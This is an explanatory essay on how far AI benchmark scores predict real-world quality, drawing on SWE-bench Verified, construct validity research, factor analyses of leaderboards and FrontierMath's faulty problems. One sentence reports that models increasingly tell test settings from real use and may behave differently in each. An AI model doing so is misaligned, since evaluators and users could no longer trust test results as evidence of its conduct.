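# Benchmark scores as proxies for real-world quality, and the problem of generalising beyond training and test data

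## What a benchmark score is and why it is used to predict quality

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The score is usually a single number, such as 80% for a system that gets 80 of 100 questions right. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) traces the word "benchmark" to land surveying, where a bench mark was a groove cut into a surface as a reference point for measuring heights.

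Most people read a benchmark score as evidence about an outcome they want from the system in use, such as code that a company can keep or a correct diagnosis that a doctor acts on. The score is a proxy, a quantity people measure because the one that matters is slow, expensive or impossible to measure. It can mislead in two ways. The test may capture too little of what makes work good, so that a system with a high score does worse than expected even on familiar kinds of cases. Or the system may meet cases unlike those in its training data or the test, where its past results may be a poor guide to how well it will do.

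### Training data, test set, metric and distribution

Engineers build a modern AI model from a large body of examples, the training data, rather than by writing out its rules. An automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit those examples. A model can do this by memorising the examples, so a good result on the training data is little evidence that it will do well on new ones. Researchers therefore score the model on a test set, made up of examples kept out of training. The metric is the rule that turns the model's answers into a number, most often the share that are correct.

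A distribution describes which cases occur and how often. Suppose 70% of the requests a software team receives are bug reports and 30% ask for new features. Those shares are part of the team's distribution, along with the programming languages involved, the size of the code and how clearly people write. Another team may receive the same kinds of request in quite different shares.

### How SWE-bench Verified works

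SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming, has all of these parts. It is derived from SWE-bench, which draws on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Users file "issues" (bug reports or requests for features), and programmers respond with "pull requests" (proposed changes to the code). In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept accepted pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, which are small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. They then ran the tests with and without each fix and dropped every case in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. The best model they tried, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of them.

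Some of those failures came from flaws in the benchmark. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 Python developers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers checking each task for vague issue descriptions and tests that would reject a valid fix. OpenAI removed a task if any one of the three reported a serious problem, which eliminated 68.3% of the tasks. From the remainder, it selected as many tasks as it could that would take more than an hour, then chose the rest at random to reach 500.

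For each task, the model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the human fix, and must change the code without seeing the tests used for grading. One issue, from the symbolic algebra library SymPy, describes a crash when a function is given the input (2*x)/(x-1). The hidden test calls the function on that same input and checks the result. For each task, the grading software runs tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, to check whether the problem is gone, and tests that passed both times, to check whether the new code has broken something else. A task counts as resolved only if all these tests pass, and the score is the percentage of the 500 tasks resolved.

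Scores have since risen almost to the maximum. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ranked first with 97% on the *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard kept by Vals AI, a company that tests models. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models.

### What the held-out method guarantees

Scoring a model on items kept out of its training is known as the held-out (or holdout) method, and under the right conditions it comes with a mathematical guarantee. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, state it in terms of two quantities. For a model f and n test items, each with an input xᵢ and a correct answer yᵢ, the empirical error is the average

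R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ is the metric applied to a single item. In the simplest case ℓ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and the familiar percentage score is 1 − R̂(f). (On SWE-bench Verified many different code changes could be right, so the hidden tests do the work of yᵢ.) The expected error is the same average over the whole distribution that the items came from:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)].

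Nobody can observe R(f) directly, since that would take an endless supply of cases. But the law of large numbers makes R̂(f) a sound estimate of R(f) if the test items are independent of the model (which, among other things, rules out training on them), are drawn independently from one distribution, and are numerous enough. This argument doesn't depend on how the model works inside, which is a large part of its appeal for systems that nobody fully understands.

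The number of items a benchmark needs depends on how precise the score must be. A score p on n items has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 80% on 500 items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 0.018. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the model's success rate on the whole distribution plausibly lies between about 76.5% and 83.5%. Halving the margin requires four times as many items.

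The margin of error shrinks near the ceiling, to about 1.5 points at 97%, but so do the gaps between models. The top three models in Vals AI's table scored 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%, which is 485, 482 and 481 tasks. Because all three attempted the same tasks, comparing them task by task is more precise than the separate margins suggest, but it still can't establish which is best. Even if the leader solved everything the runner-up solved and three tasks more, the difference could easily be chance. When two equally good models get different results on only three tasks, the same model solves all three a quarter of the time.

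SWE-bench Verified also meets the conditions only in part, so 3.5 points is best read as a minimum. Brand and Denain (2025) found in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that nearly half of the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django, and over 80% from five projects. Tasks from the same project share code and conventions, so a model that solves one is more likely to solve another. The 500 tasks therefore provide less information about Python projects in general than 500 independent draws would. The selection also deliberately favoured longer tasks, so the set is not a simple random sample even of the tasks that survived review.

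The assumption that the test data are independent of the model is even weaker. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, remarks that machine-learning researchers put their test sets on the internet for anyone to use, while statisticians would keep them locked in a vault. The issues and fixes in SWE-bench Verified were public from the start, which makes the benchmark prone to contamination, the presence of test items or their solutions in a model's training data.

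### Why scores stand in for outcomes

Testing a system on every input and in every setting it might meet is infeasible. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) gives this as the basic reason for benchmarks, which use a representative set of examples instead. Benchmarks can also be cheap and quick to run. Claude Opus 5 averaged $1.29 and under ten minutes per task, or about $645 for the whole benchmark. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.6 points lower and cost ten cents per task, or about $50 in total. The tasks are independent, so they can run in parallel. At this cost and speed, a developer can repeat the test many times while a model is still in training.

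This arrangement still relies on human judgement, but only once, at the start. Three reviews for each of 1,699 tasks make about 5,100 reviews, which don't have to be repeated for later models because software applies the same tests to all of them. Having experts grade each new model's work directly means paying for that labour every time. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls such grading resource-intensive but recommends more of it.

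Real-world outcomes are harder to use than benchmark scores. To find out directly whether a coding model improves its software, a company would have to use the model for months and wait for faults to surface. If faults did become rarer, the cause might be the model, a new reviewer, or easier work that quarter. Another company, with different code and staff, could not compare its results with the first company's. By the time either had an answer, the model's developer might well have replaced it.

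Benchmarks were originally used to compare systems. In the 1960s AI researchers promised their funders a great deal and delivered little of it. In 1966, for example, two leading figures at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave a group of students one summer to build a significant part of a visual system. The US defence research agency DARPA, a main source of the money, needed a way to tell whether researchers were making progress. In the late 1980s it settled on what researchers now call the Common Task Framework, which took hold first in speech and language research. As Freiesleben and Zezulka describe it, every team worked on the same concrete problem with the same public data, and DARPA judged them on data they had not seen. A funder choosing between teams mainly needs to know which system did better on the shared problem. It is much harder to use the same score to predict how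 well a system will serve a particular user.

People now routinely use benchmark scores to predict quality. SWE-bench Verified became standard in announcements of new models, and OpenAI also used it to track and forecast how autonomously its models could act, one of the risks its safety framework covers. Chief executives quote benchmark results to shareholders. A buyer can read a model's accuracy, price and speed from a single row of Vals AI's table. In early 2025, Eriksson and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre identified several places where the European Union's AI Act relies on benchmarks, including the accuracy requirements for high-risk systems and the decision on which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

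Outside groups that monitor AI progress also depend on benchmark scores, and have to keep changing the benchmarks they use. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety announced that its public dashboard would track SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI reports that the best models' scores on the new benchmark's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

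### Four steps from a score to quality

Suppose a company reads that a model scores 80% on SWE-bench Verified and concludes that the model will handle most of the company's programming work well. Freiesleben and Zezulka would write this conclusion as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M supports an inference I only together with assumptions A. They borrow the psychologist Michael Kane's comparison of an inference to a bridge with several spans, where the failure of one can bring down the whole bridge. They divide the bridge somewhat differently, but the company's conclusion depends on four spans: from the sampled items to the whole distribution of tasks they came from, from the task to an ability, from the metric to the value of the work, and from the test conditions to the conditions of use. The statistical guarantee covers only the first span.

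That distribution is narrow. It consists of already fixed issues from a dozen well-known Python projects. Each issue has a test that checks the fix, and three reviewers found it clear and fair. For tasks of this kind, the company may expect a success rate near 80%, subject to the margin of error and the reservations about sampling and contamination.

To conclude from this that "the model is a good programmer", the company has to assume that these tasks require the ability it has in mind. Brand and Denain report that 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, 9% add new features and 4% reorganise existing code, and that about nine in ten would take an experienced engineer less than an hour. Adding ten thousand more small bug fixes would nearly eliminate the margin of error but would not show whether the model can design a new system. This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test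 measures the ability it is meant to measure.

The metric also has to reflect what the work is worth. SWE-bench Verified counts every task equally, however long the fix takes. Only 45 of the 500 tasks would take an engineer more than an hour, so a model could fail all of them and still score 91%. That score would be a poor guide for a company whose backlog consists of long jobs. The tests can also pass a change that breaks something they don't cover, or reject a correct one. In a task from the code checker Pylint, for example, the hidden tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.

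Finally, the company will not use the model the way the testers did. A difference between the cases on a test and those in use is called a distribution shift. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes a set-up in which the model works by itself in a bare Linux environment without network access. The model can read and write only a fixed amount of text, and it is told to leave the tests alone. Epoch AI also leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on its machines. An engineer at the company would more likely give the model a vaguer request about private code and then ask for changes to the result.

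A model's score also depends on its harness, the software, prompts and tools through which it runs. In Vals AI's results, GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% with a minimal harness that offers only a command line, and 76.4% with Codex, OpenAI's own coding product. The difference was larger when models were weaker. In 2024 OpenAI noted that GPT-4's score on an easier version of the benchmark ranged from 2.7% to 28.3%, depending on the harness. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, so testers can no longer assume that a model behaves the same way in both.

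## When a score stands for an ability

Calling a model a good programmer because it does well on SWE-bench Verified means inferring an ability from a score. Such an ability is a construct, a property that testers care about but can't observe directly. Psychologists have long had the same problem measuring intelligence and personality. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed a way to handle it in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. The tester first says how the trait should show up in many kinds of observation, including other tests, and then checks whether the scores fit. The tester judges construct validity from all of that evidence together.

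### Kinds of evidence for construct validity

Content validity is the degree to which a test's items cover everything important about the construct. SWE-bench Verified has little content validity as a test of software engineering because it consists mostly of small bug fixes. Whole collections of benchmarks can also have gaps. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an analysis that matched 194,955 benchmark questions to the model capabilities relevant to the European Union's AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% concerned the tendency to hallucinate (to present falsehoods as fact) and 31.2% concerned reliable performance. The analysis found no questions about self-replication or evading human oversight.

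Convergent and discriminant validity come from a 1959 paper by the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske. A test has convergent validity if it agrees with other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity if it agrees less with tests of different abilities. Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring several traits, each in several ways, and putting all the correlations in one table. (A correlation of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no linear relationship.) Suppose a researcher gives a group of models a maths test and a law test, each in a multiple-choice and a free-answer version. If the multiple-choice maths scores correlate at 0.9 with the multiple-choice law scores but at only 0.5 with the free-answer maths scores, the format matters more than the subject, and the researcher would have a poor case for calling the maths scores a measure of mathematical ability.

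Predictive validity is how well a score predicts a later or separate outcome. For a coding benchmark, the outcome might be the share of a model's changes that a project's maintainers accept over the next six months. Buyers probably care about this evidence most, but it is hard to get because somebody has to wait for the outcome and record it.

Samuel Messick, who studied educational testing, later argued that all these kinds of evidence bear on a single judgement about what a score means and whether it justifies how people use it. On that view, nobody can certify a benchmark as valid once and for all. A score on SWE-bench Verified might justify choosing one model over another for small Python fixes, but not a decision about how many programmers to hire.

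### The argument against general benchmarks

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that some abilities may be too broad for any test to measure. Their main examples were ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks. Researchers had come to treat results on these as progress towards general vision and general language understanding.

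Raji and colleagues pointed out that any benchmark has a limited number of items, which particular people chose in a particular setting. Those items can't be a representative sample of the tasks that make up "understanding language" or "intelligence", because nobody can list all of those tasks. A high score therefore supports a claim only about tasks like those on the test. They recommended narrower claims and a wider range of evaluation methods instead of a bigger general benchmark.

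Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that combining the many imperfect mathematics benchmarks should give a better estimate of whether a model can do mathematics than any one of them. If 25 benchmarks each have an independent error of 10 points, their average has an error of 2 points. But averaging doesn't remove an error that the benchmarks share. If all 25 use multiple choice, and that format inflates a model's scores by 5 points, it inflates the average by 5 points too.

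Another reply is that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so a psychologist can learn something about general ability from a modest set of tests. If AI models are similar, a benchmark doesn't have to include every task, only enough to place a model on a scale that also applies to other tasks. Researchers can check this only for tasks that somebody has already turned into a test, so Raji and colleagues' objection still stands for all the others.

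### How often benchmark makers provide evidence

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how the makers of language model benchmarks support their claims. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 2,189. A language model then cut these to 522, of which 29 expert reviewers kept 445. For each benchmark, a reviewer answered a fixed set of questions about the ability it was meant to measure, the tasks, the metric and the authors' claims.

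Only 53.4% of the papers presented any evidence of construct validity. This count is lenient, since it includes papers whose authors suggested that their design captured users' intentions better than earlier designs. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the other 84% would have to check for themselves whether a two-point lead was more than chance.

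About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% of the papers compared their results with a more realistic setting. Reusing existing questions can also make scores misleading. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on AIME is a poor guide to how it handles large numbers.

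These percentages depend on the reviewers' judgement. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review found that the makers of almost half of these benchmarks report no evidence of their quality, though those benchmarks may still be good.

### Whether tests with the same label agree

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, collected the kind of evidence that Campbell and Fiske had in mind. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured. Seventeen covered capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 covered safety concepts such as bias and the refusal of harmful requests. They excluded four benchmarks on which the models' scores were too similar and four whose results depended heavily on how models formatted their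 answers. For every pair of the remaining 48, they calculated how closely the two benchmarks' rankings of the models matched.

Capability benchmarks with the same label ranked the models similarly, which is evidence of convergent validity. But reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as closely as they agreed with one another. Except for summarisation, sharing a label made little difference to how closely capability benchmarks agreed. Safety benchmarks for bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content often agreed only weakly with others of the same label, and some pairs ranked the models in roughly opposite orders. Some of these tests may be bad, or a word like "bias" may cover several different things.

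Desai and colleagues found that the correlation between two benchmarks depended more on whether they shared a format (multiple choice, exact-match answers, or free answers graded by another language model) than on whether they were meant to measure the same concept. They estimated that a shared format added 0.275 to the correlation and a shared concept added 0.138. When they distinguished only between benchmarks graded by a language model and all others, the effect of format rose to 0.526 and the effect of the concept disappeared. Averaging many benchmarks would not remove the error due to format unless the benchmarks also varied in format.

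BBQ, a widely used test of bias, seems to measure reasoning more than bias when developers report it as accuracy. A typical question describes a man and a woman who often go to the gym together and asks which one is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't say. A model may get this wrong because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). A developer could therefore improve a model's reasoning and appear to have reduced its bias. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

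The overlap between reasoning and knowledge is harder to interpret, because two tests can require different skills and still rank models in the same order if developers tend to improve both skills at once. Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability from their correlations, which they name as a limitation.

### One factor behind most scores

Scores on different tests are correlated, which makes it hard to tell abilities apart but is also the best argument for taking the scores seriously. If models that do well on one test also tend to do well on others, the flaws of any one test matter less. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024), for example, found an average correlation of 0.73 between twelve tests across 591 models.

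Researchers usually study such patterns with factor analysis, which treats each score as a weighted sum of a few unobserved quantities plus a remainder peculiar to the test. For a model's standardised score zⱼ on benchmark j,

zⱼ = λⱼ₁f₁ + … + λⱼₖfₖ + εⱼ.

Here the factors f₁ to fₖ describe the model, and the loadings λⱼ₁ to λⱼₖ are their weights on that benchmark. The remainder εⱼ contains measurement error and anything that only this benchmark requires. When one factor has high loadings on every test, psychologists call it a general factor. Charles Spearman described one in human test results in 1904.

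A general factor need not be a single ability. Among children aged 6 to 12, scores in reading, arithmetic and sprinting are correlated because older children do better at all three, even though reading and sprinting are different skills. Size can have a similar effect on the scores of AI models. Zhu (2026) reports in *One Capability or Many?* that Kearns's study of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of model results, used an ordinary factor analysis and found one factor with 72% of the variance that the tests shared. This factor tracked the number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. Removing the expected effect of size from every score lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48.

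So size explains a good part of the agreement, but far from all of it. Kearns proposes a model in which size influences a set of capabilities, which in turn influence the scores, with some measurement error. It predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting better than an existing method that derives capabilities from scores without allowing for that error. It also fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis, which ignores size.

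### Zhu's test of economic benchmarks

Zhu asked whether benchmarks that imitate paid work measure anything that exam-like benchmarks miss. The data came from the leaderboard of the testing company Artificial Analysis on July 6, 2026, and covered 421 model configurations and 12 benchmarks. A configuration is one model at one setting for how much it reasons before answering. Zhu counted four benchmarks as economic: GDPval, which compares pieces of professional work; Terminal-Bench v2.1, which consists of command-line tasks; and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking, in which a model serves a simulated customer. The main tests used only the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Zhu fixed four hypotheses and the criteria for passing before the analysis.

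The twelve benchmarks all correlated positively with one another, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. To decide how many factors the data justified, Zhu compared the scores with tables of random numbers of the same size. The first factor accounted for as much variance as 9.53 of the 12 benchmarks, above the 95th percentile of 1.79 for random data. The second accounted for only as much as 0.91 of a benchmark, below the corresponding threshold of 1.57, so this test supported a single factor.

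Zhu also extracted three factors to see how dominant the first was. A factor's contribution is the sum of its squared loadings, and the three sums were 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32. The first factor's share of the common variance was therefore 7.79/10.45, or 74.5%.

Developers of recent models mostly keep parameter counts secret, so Zhu looked at release dates instead. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the first factor (R² = 0.505). When Zhu subtracted each benchmark's trend over time and repeated the factor analysis, the first factor's share fell by 14.9 percentage points to 59.6%, just short of the 15-point drop that Zhu had required in advance. The size of the drop was also very uncertain because there were so few configurations (95% interval −5.3 to 32.7 points). Release date is clearly linked to the general factor, but it is unclear how much of that factor it explains.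 The subtraction also removes real progress, since newer models are generally better.

The economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. After the adjustment for release date, the comparison with random data still supported only one factor. In the three-factor version, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same factor, but so did AA-Omniscience, a test of broad knowledge. Its loading was 0.69, higher than the 0.54 and 0.50 of the two customer-service tests. This makes it hard to call the factor economic ability.

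In the last test, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A model's average on those eleven explained 77% of the variance in the economic benchmarks, and using three factors instead of the average raised this to 81%. The improvement is small but unlikely to be due to chance. Mean squared error fell by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where predicting the average score for every model would give an error of about 1.

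The gain from using three factors depends on the prediction method. The figures above come from ridge regression, a linear method, which adds up its inputs with fixed weights. Elastic net, also linear, gave nearly the same gain, 0.036. Zhu also tried two methods built from decision trees, which sort models into groups with yes-or-no questions. Using three factors made their predictions worse, by 0.23 for random forests and 0.18 for gradient boosting. Zhu gives more weight to the linear methods because they fitted the economic benchmarks better, and 96 rows are few for a tree to learn from. But the plan had not specified a method, so the positive result depends on a choice made later.

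The gain isn't good evidence of a distinct economic ability, for two reasons. First, using three factors also improved the linear predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by 0.048 on average, so the extra information wasn't specific to work-like tests. Second, when Zhu hid one economic benchmark, such as GDPval, the other three were still among the predictors. A better test would hide all four at once, which Zhu did not do.

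The two approaches can disagree without either being wrong, because a new factor must explain a lot of shared variance to stand out from random data, while a prediction can improve detectably with much less. A leaderboard operator therefore has some reason to report the benchmarks separately, even though a single average captures most of the differences between models.

### Predicting scores that nobody has measured

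Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, used the overlap between benchmarks to estimate missing scores. They compiled public results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which covered only 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They estimated the rest using two numbers for each model and two for each benchmark.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that a model has the numbers 2 and 0.5, and a benchmark has the numbers 1 and −1. Multiplying them in pairs and adding gives 2 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1.5. The function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts this into a value between 0 and 1, here 0.82, so the predicted score is 82%. A computer adjusts all the numbers until the predictions match the known scores as closely as possible, then uses them to predict the missing scores in the table.

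Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid known benchmark scores and predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points. Given a model's results on five well-chosen benchmarks, they predicted the rest of its public scores with a median error of 3.93 points. They also tested the method on 27 models, using only five of each model's own scores and data from before its release. The median error was 4.83 points, so the method works nearly as well on new models as on old ones.

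The predictions are accurate enough to tell whether a model belongs near the top of a table or in the middle, but not to choose among the top three on SWE-bench Verified, which are 0.8 points apart. They put 92.1% of pairs of models in the right order, but only with an allowance of five points on the true scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos don't think developers can stop running the other benchmarks. Running one can still show where a model fails or whether it was trained on the test data.

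Choosing a model by a single overall score can also lead to the wrong choice for a particular job. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI in math* page reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the research group's general capability index with 166, to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On the group's software engineering index, Fable 5.1 was ahead by 167 to 164. A company choosing a coding model by the general index alone would have picked the one with the lower coding score.

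### From scores to outcomes

All of this is evidence that scores predict other scores. People who use benchmarks often need evidence for a different claim, either that a score predicts an outcome or that it ranks models correctly. A benchmark could predict scores on twenty similar benchmarks without predicting whether a company keeps the code that a model writes. Another could overstate every model's success rate by 20 points and still rank the models correctly. A score could also be a good guide to outcomes across the whole range of models but not distinguish the best two.

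In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested 23 models on four well-known multiple-choice benchmarks of common sense: WinoGrande, HellaSwag, Social IQA and Physical IQA. They then tested the same models on eight other tasks that should require common sense, such as recognising sarcasm, understanding indirect requests and working out what a person in a story wrongly believes. If the benchmarks measure an ability that carries over, models that do well on them should also do well on the other tasks.

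Commonsense scores helped predict results on only a few tasks. Gevers and Daelemans fitted a prediction to five families of models, such as Llama and Gemma, and tested it on the sixth. A prediction based only on a model's size and its scores on three benchmarks unrelated to common sense explained almost none of the variation in scores on TRIP, a test of physical reasoning, and did worse than a constant guess on a task about false beliefs. With the commonsense scores added, it explained 45% of the variation for TRIP and 48% for false beliefs. No version of the prediction beat a constant guess for sarcasm or for CEI, another task on social and emotional reasoning.

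Models' rankings on commonsense benchmarks matched their rankings on the eight tasks poorly. Between a benchmark and a task, a model moved by six places on average, compared with 7.7 places if a list of 23 models were shuffled at random. Even at best, the top three on a benchmark and the top three on a task shared little more than one model on average.

Gevers and Daelemans also tried revised versions of the four benchmarks, including a paraphrase of WinoGrande that they had helped to write. The makers of these versions had either filtered out problematic questions or changed the wording. Scores on the revised versions predicted the eight tasks no better than scores on the originals. The clearest difference was on the false-belief task, which correlated at 0.88 with scores on the original WinoGrande but at only 0.35 with scores on the paraphrase. Cleaning up a benchmark is worth doing for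 other reasons, but it doesn't automatically make the score more useful.

Some of the weak results may be noise. CEI had only 31 questions, so a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 18 points, and no benchmark could predict such scores well. The models were also fairly old and small by current standards, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. More importantly, the eight tasks are themselves tests, not real uses of the models. Studies in which people judge finished work come closer to measuring real-world quality.

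Benchmarks that imitate use don't fully close this gap either. In τ-Bench, an earlier relative of the customer-service tests in Zhu's data, a language model plays the customer. Caban describes an experiment in which the tested models' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. The simulated customers also made hard tasks look harder than they were with real people, and moderately difficult ones easier.

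### Choosing among models with similar scores

Even a benchmark with high predictive validity may be of little help to buyers, because they usually compare only a few of the best models, whose scores are close together. The correlation between score and real-world quality tends to be weaker within such a narrow range, an effect statisticians call range restriction.

Suppose that scores correlate at 0.8 with some outcome across all models, and that both are on a scale where their standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 1. The score then accounts for 0.8² = 0.64 of the variance in the outcome, and everything else accounts for the remaining 0.36. Now take only the leading models, whose scores spread 30% as widely. Variance depends on the square of the spread, so the part due to the score shrinks to 0.64 × 0.3² = 0.058. The part due to everything else is still 0.36. The correlation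 among the leading models is therefore

√(0.058 / (0.058 + 0.36)) ≈ 0.37.

If the correlation between score and outcome is r in one group, it is rk/√(1 − r² + r²k²) in a group whose scores are spread k times as widely. The formula assumes that the outcome rises with the score in a straight line and that the scatter around the line is the same everywhere.

The benchmark in this example is no worse than before, because a ten-point difference in score still predicts the same difference in outcome. But the leading models now differ by less than ten points. If scores and outcomes both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the higher-scoring of two models picked at random from the whole range has the better outcome about 80% of the time. Among the leading models, the figure is about 62%, which is not much better than chance.

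The same caution applies to the high correlations between benchmarks. Zhu's average of 0.79 comes from models released at different times, and a leaderboard that mixes them ranks them largely by age. Zhu recommends comparing models from the same release period, and most buyers are choosing among such models. Their scores will usually be closer together, so the correlation between benchmarks is likely to be lower for them than the published average.

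### When the level is wrong and the order is right

A benchmark can also rank models about correctly while badly misstating how much they can do. Epoch AI's FrontierMath consists of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, most of them unpublished. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* cites Epoch AI's original estimate that 7% of the problems contained errors. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

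Epoch AI released a corrected version on June 12. According to the change log in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), Epoch AI fixed 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338, so 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%, had something wrong. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that all models scored higher on the new version but that their rankings were similar. Claude Fable 5 came first, with 87% on the three easier tiers and 88% on the hardest.

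Models could keep the same order even with this many errors. If a third of the problems have a wrong answer on file, a model that solves them correctly gets no credit for them. Provided the faulty problems are as hard as the rest, a model that can solve 90% of all the problems will score 60%, and one that can solve 60% will score 40%. Both scores are too low, and the gap has shrunk from 30 points to 20, but the better model is still ahead. (Rankings of image classifiers were similarly stable when researchers collected new test photographs.) The order would be less reliable if the errors were concentrated in the problems that only the best models can solve.

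The faulty problems therefore did little harm to people who used FrontierMath to find out which model was ahead, but they misled people who used it to judge how much mathematics the models could do, possibly including Epoch AI. Its earlier article had estimated that the models of the time could solve at most about 70% of the problems, even with many attempts. The models probably couldn't solve some of the other 30% because those problems were faulty.

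## What a passing score leaves out about the work

Even a benchmark with no faulty questions can record only a small part of what makes work good. The metric reduces everything a model did on a task to one number, often just pass or fail, and then averages those numbers across tasks. Both steps discard information that the people who use the work may need.

### What the metric does not record

Automatic scoring works best when a task has one right answer or a test that a computer can run, so benchmark makers tend to check those things and leave out the rest. *DAYJOB* (2026), a paper from Surge AI, which sells training data, introduces a benchmark of tax work and includes an example. A client, Anna, moved out of her flat in August 2024 and wants to know whether to complete its sale in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent (a model that works through a task by itself, using tools) correctly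 concluded that either date would satisfy the residence rule for a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit. But the rule requires two years of residence in the five years before the sale, so Anna stops qualifying around the end of August 2027, and the agent didn't mention that. A test that compared its answer with a key would give it full marks, even though Anna could lose the tax break if the sale fell through and the next buyer took until autumn 2027.

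An average score hides which cases a model gets right. Suppose 70% of a software team's requests are bug reports and 30% are feature requests, and a model resolves every bug report but only a third of the feature requests. Its score on that mix is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × ⅓ = 80%. For a team with the opposite mix, the same model would score 53%.

A model could also score 80% by solving each task on four out of five attempts. The team would find this model harder to use, because they couldn't simply give it the bug reports and leave the features to people. If the attempts were independent, the model would solve a given task five times in a row only 33% of the time.

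Scores also tend to leave out time and money. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came first on an index kept by the testing company Artificial Analysis, but averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. It took more than four minutes to start answering. Those delays are fine for work that can run overnight but not for somebody waiting at a screen. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recommends the model for long and difficult tasks but finds it no better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes.

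Developers can publish the time a model takes per task alongside its score. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes.

### Costly errors and long chains of steps

The percentage of correct answers treats all errors alike. Suppose system A is right 95% of the time and each of its errors costs 100, while system B is right 92% of the time and each of its errors costs 10. The expected loss per task is the error rate times the cost of an error:

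A: 0.05 × 100 = 5
B: 0.08 × 10 = 0.8

System A would rank higher than System B on a leaderboard but cost its user more than six times as much. To match B's cost, it would have to be right 99.2% of the time. If a system makes several kinds of error, with probabilities pᵢ and costs cᵢ, its expected loss is Σ pᵢcᵢ. Ranking systems by accuracy treats all the costs as equal.

Some errors do more harm because they are harder to notice. When a model can't open a file, a message saying so wastes a few minutes, but people may act on made-up contents. The harm also depends on how the output is used. A wrong date matters much less in a draft that an editor will check than in a court filing.

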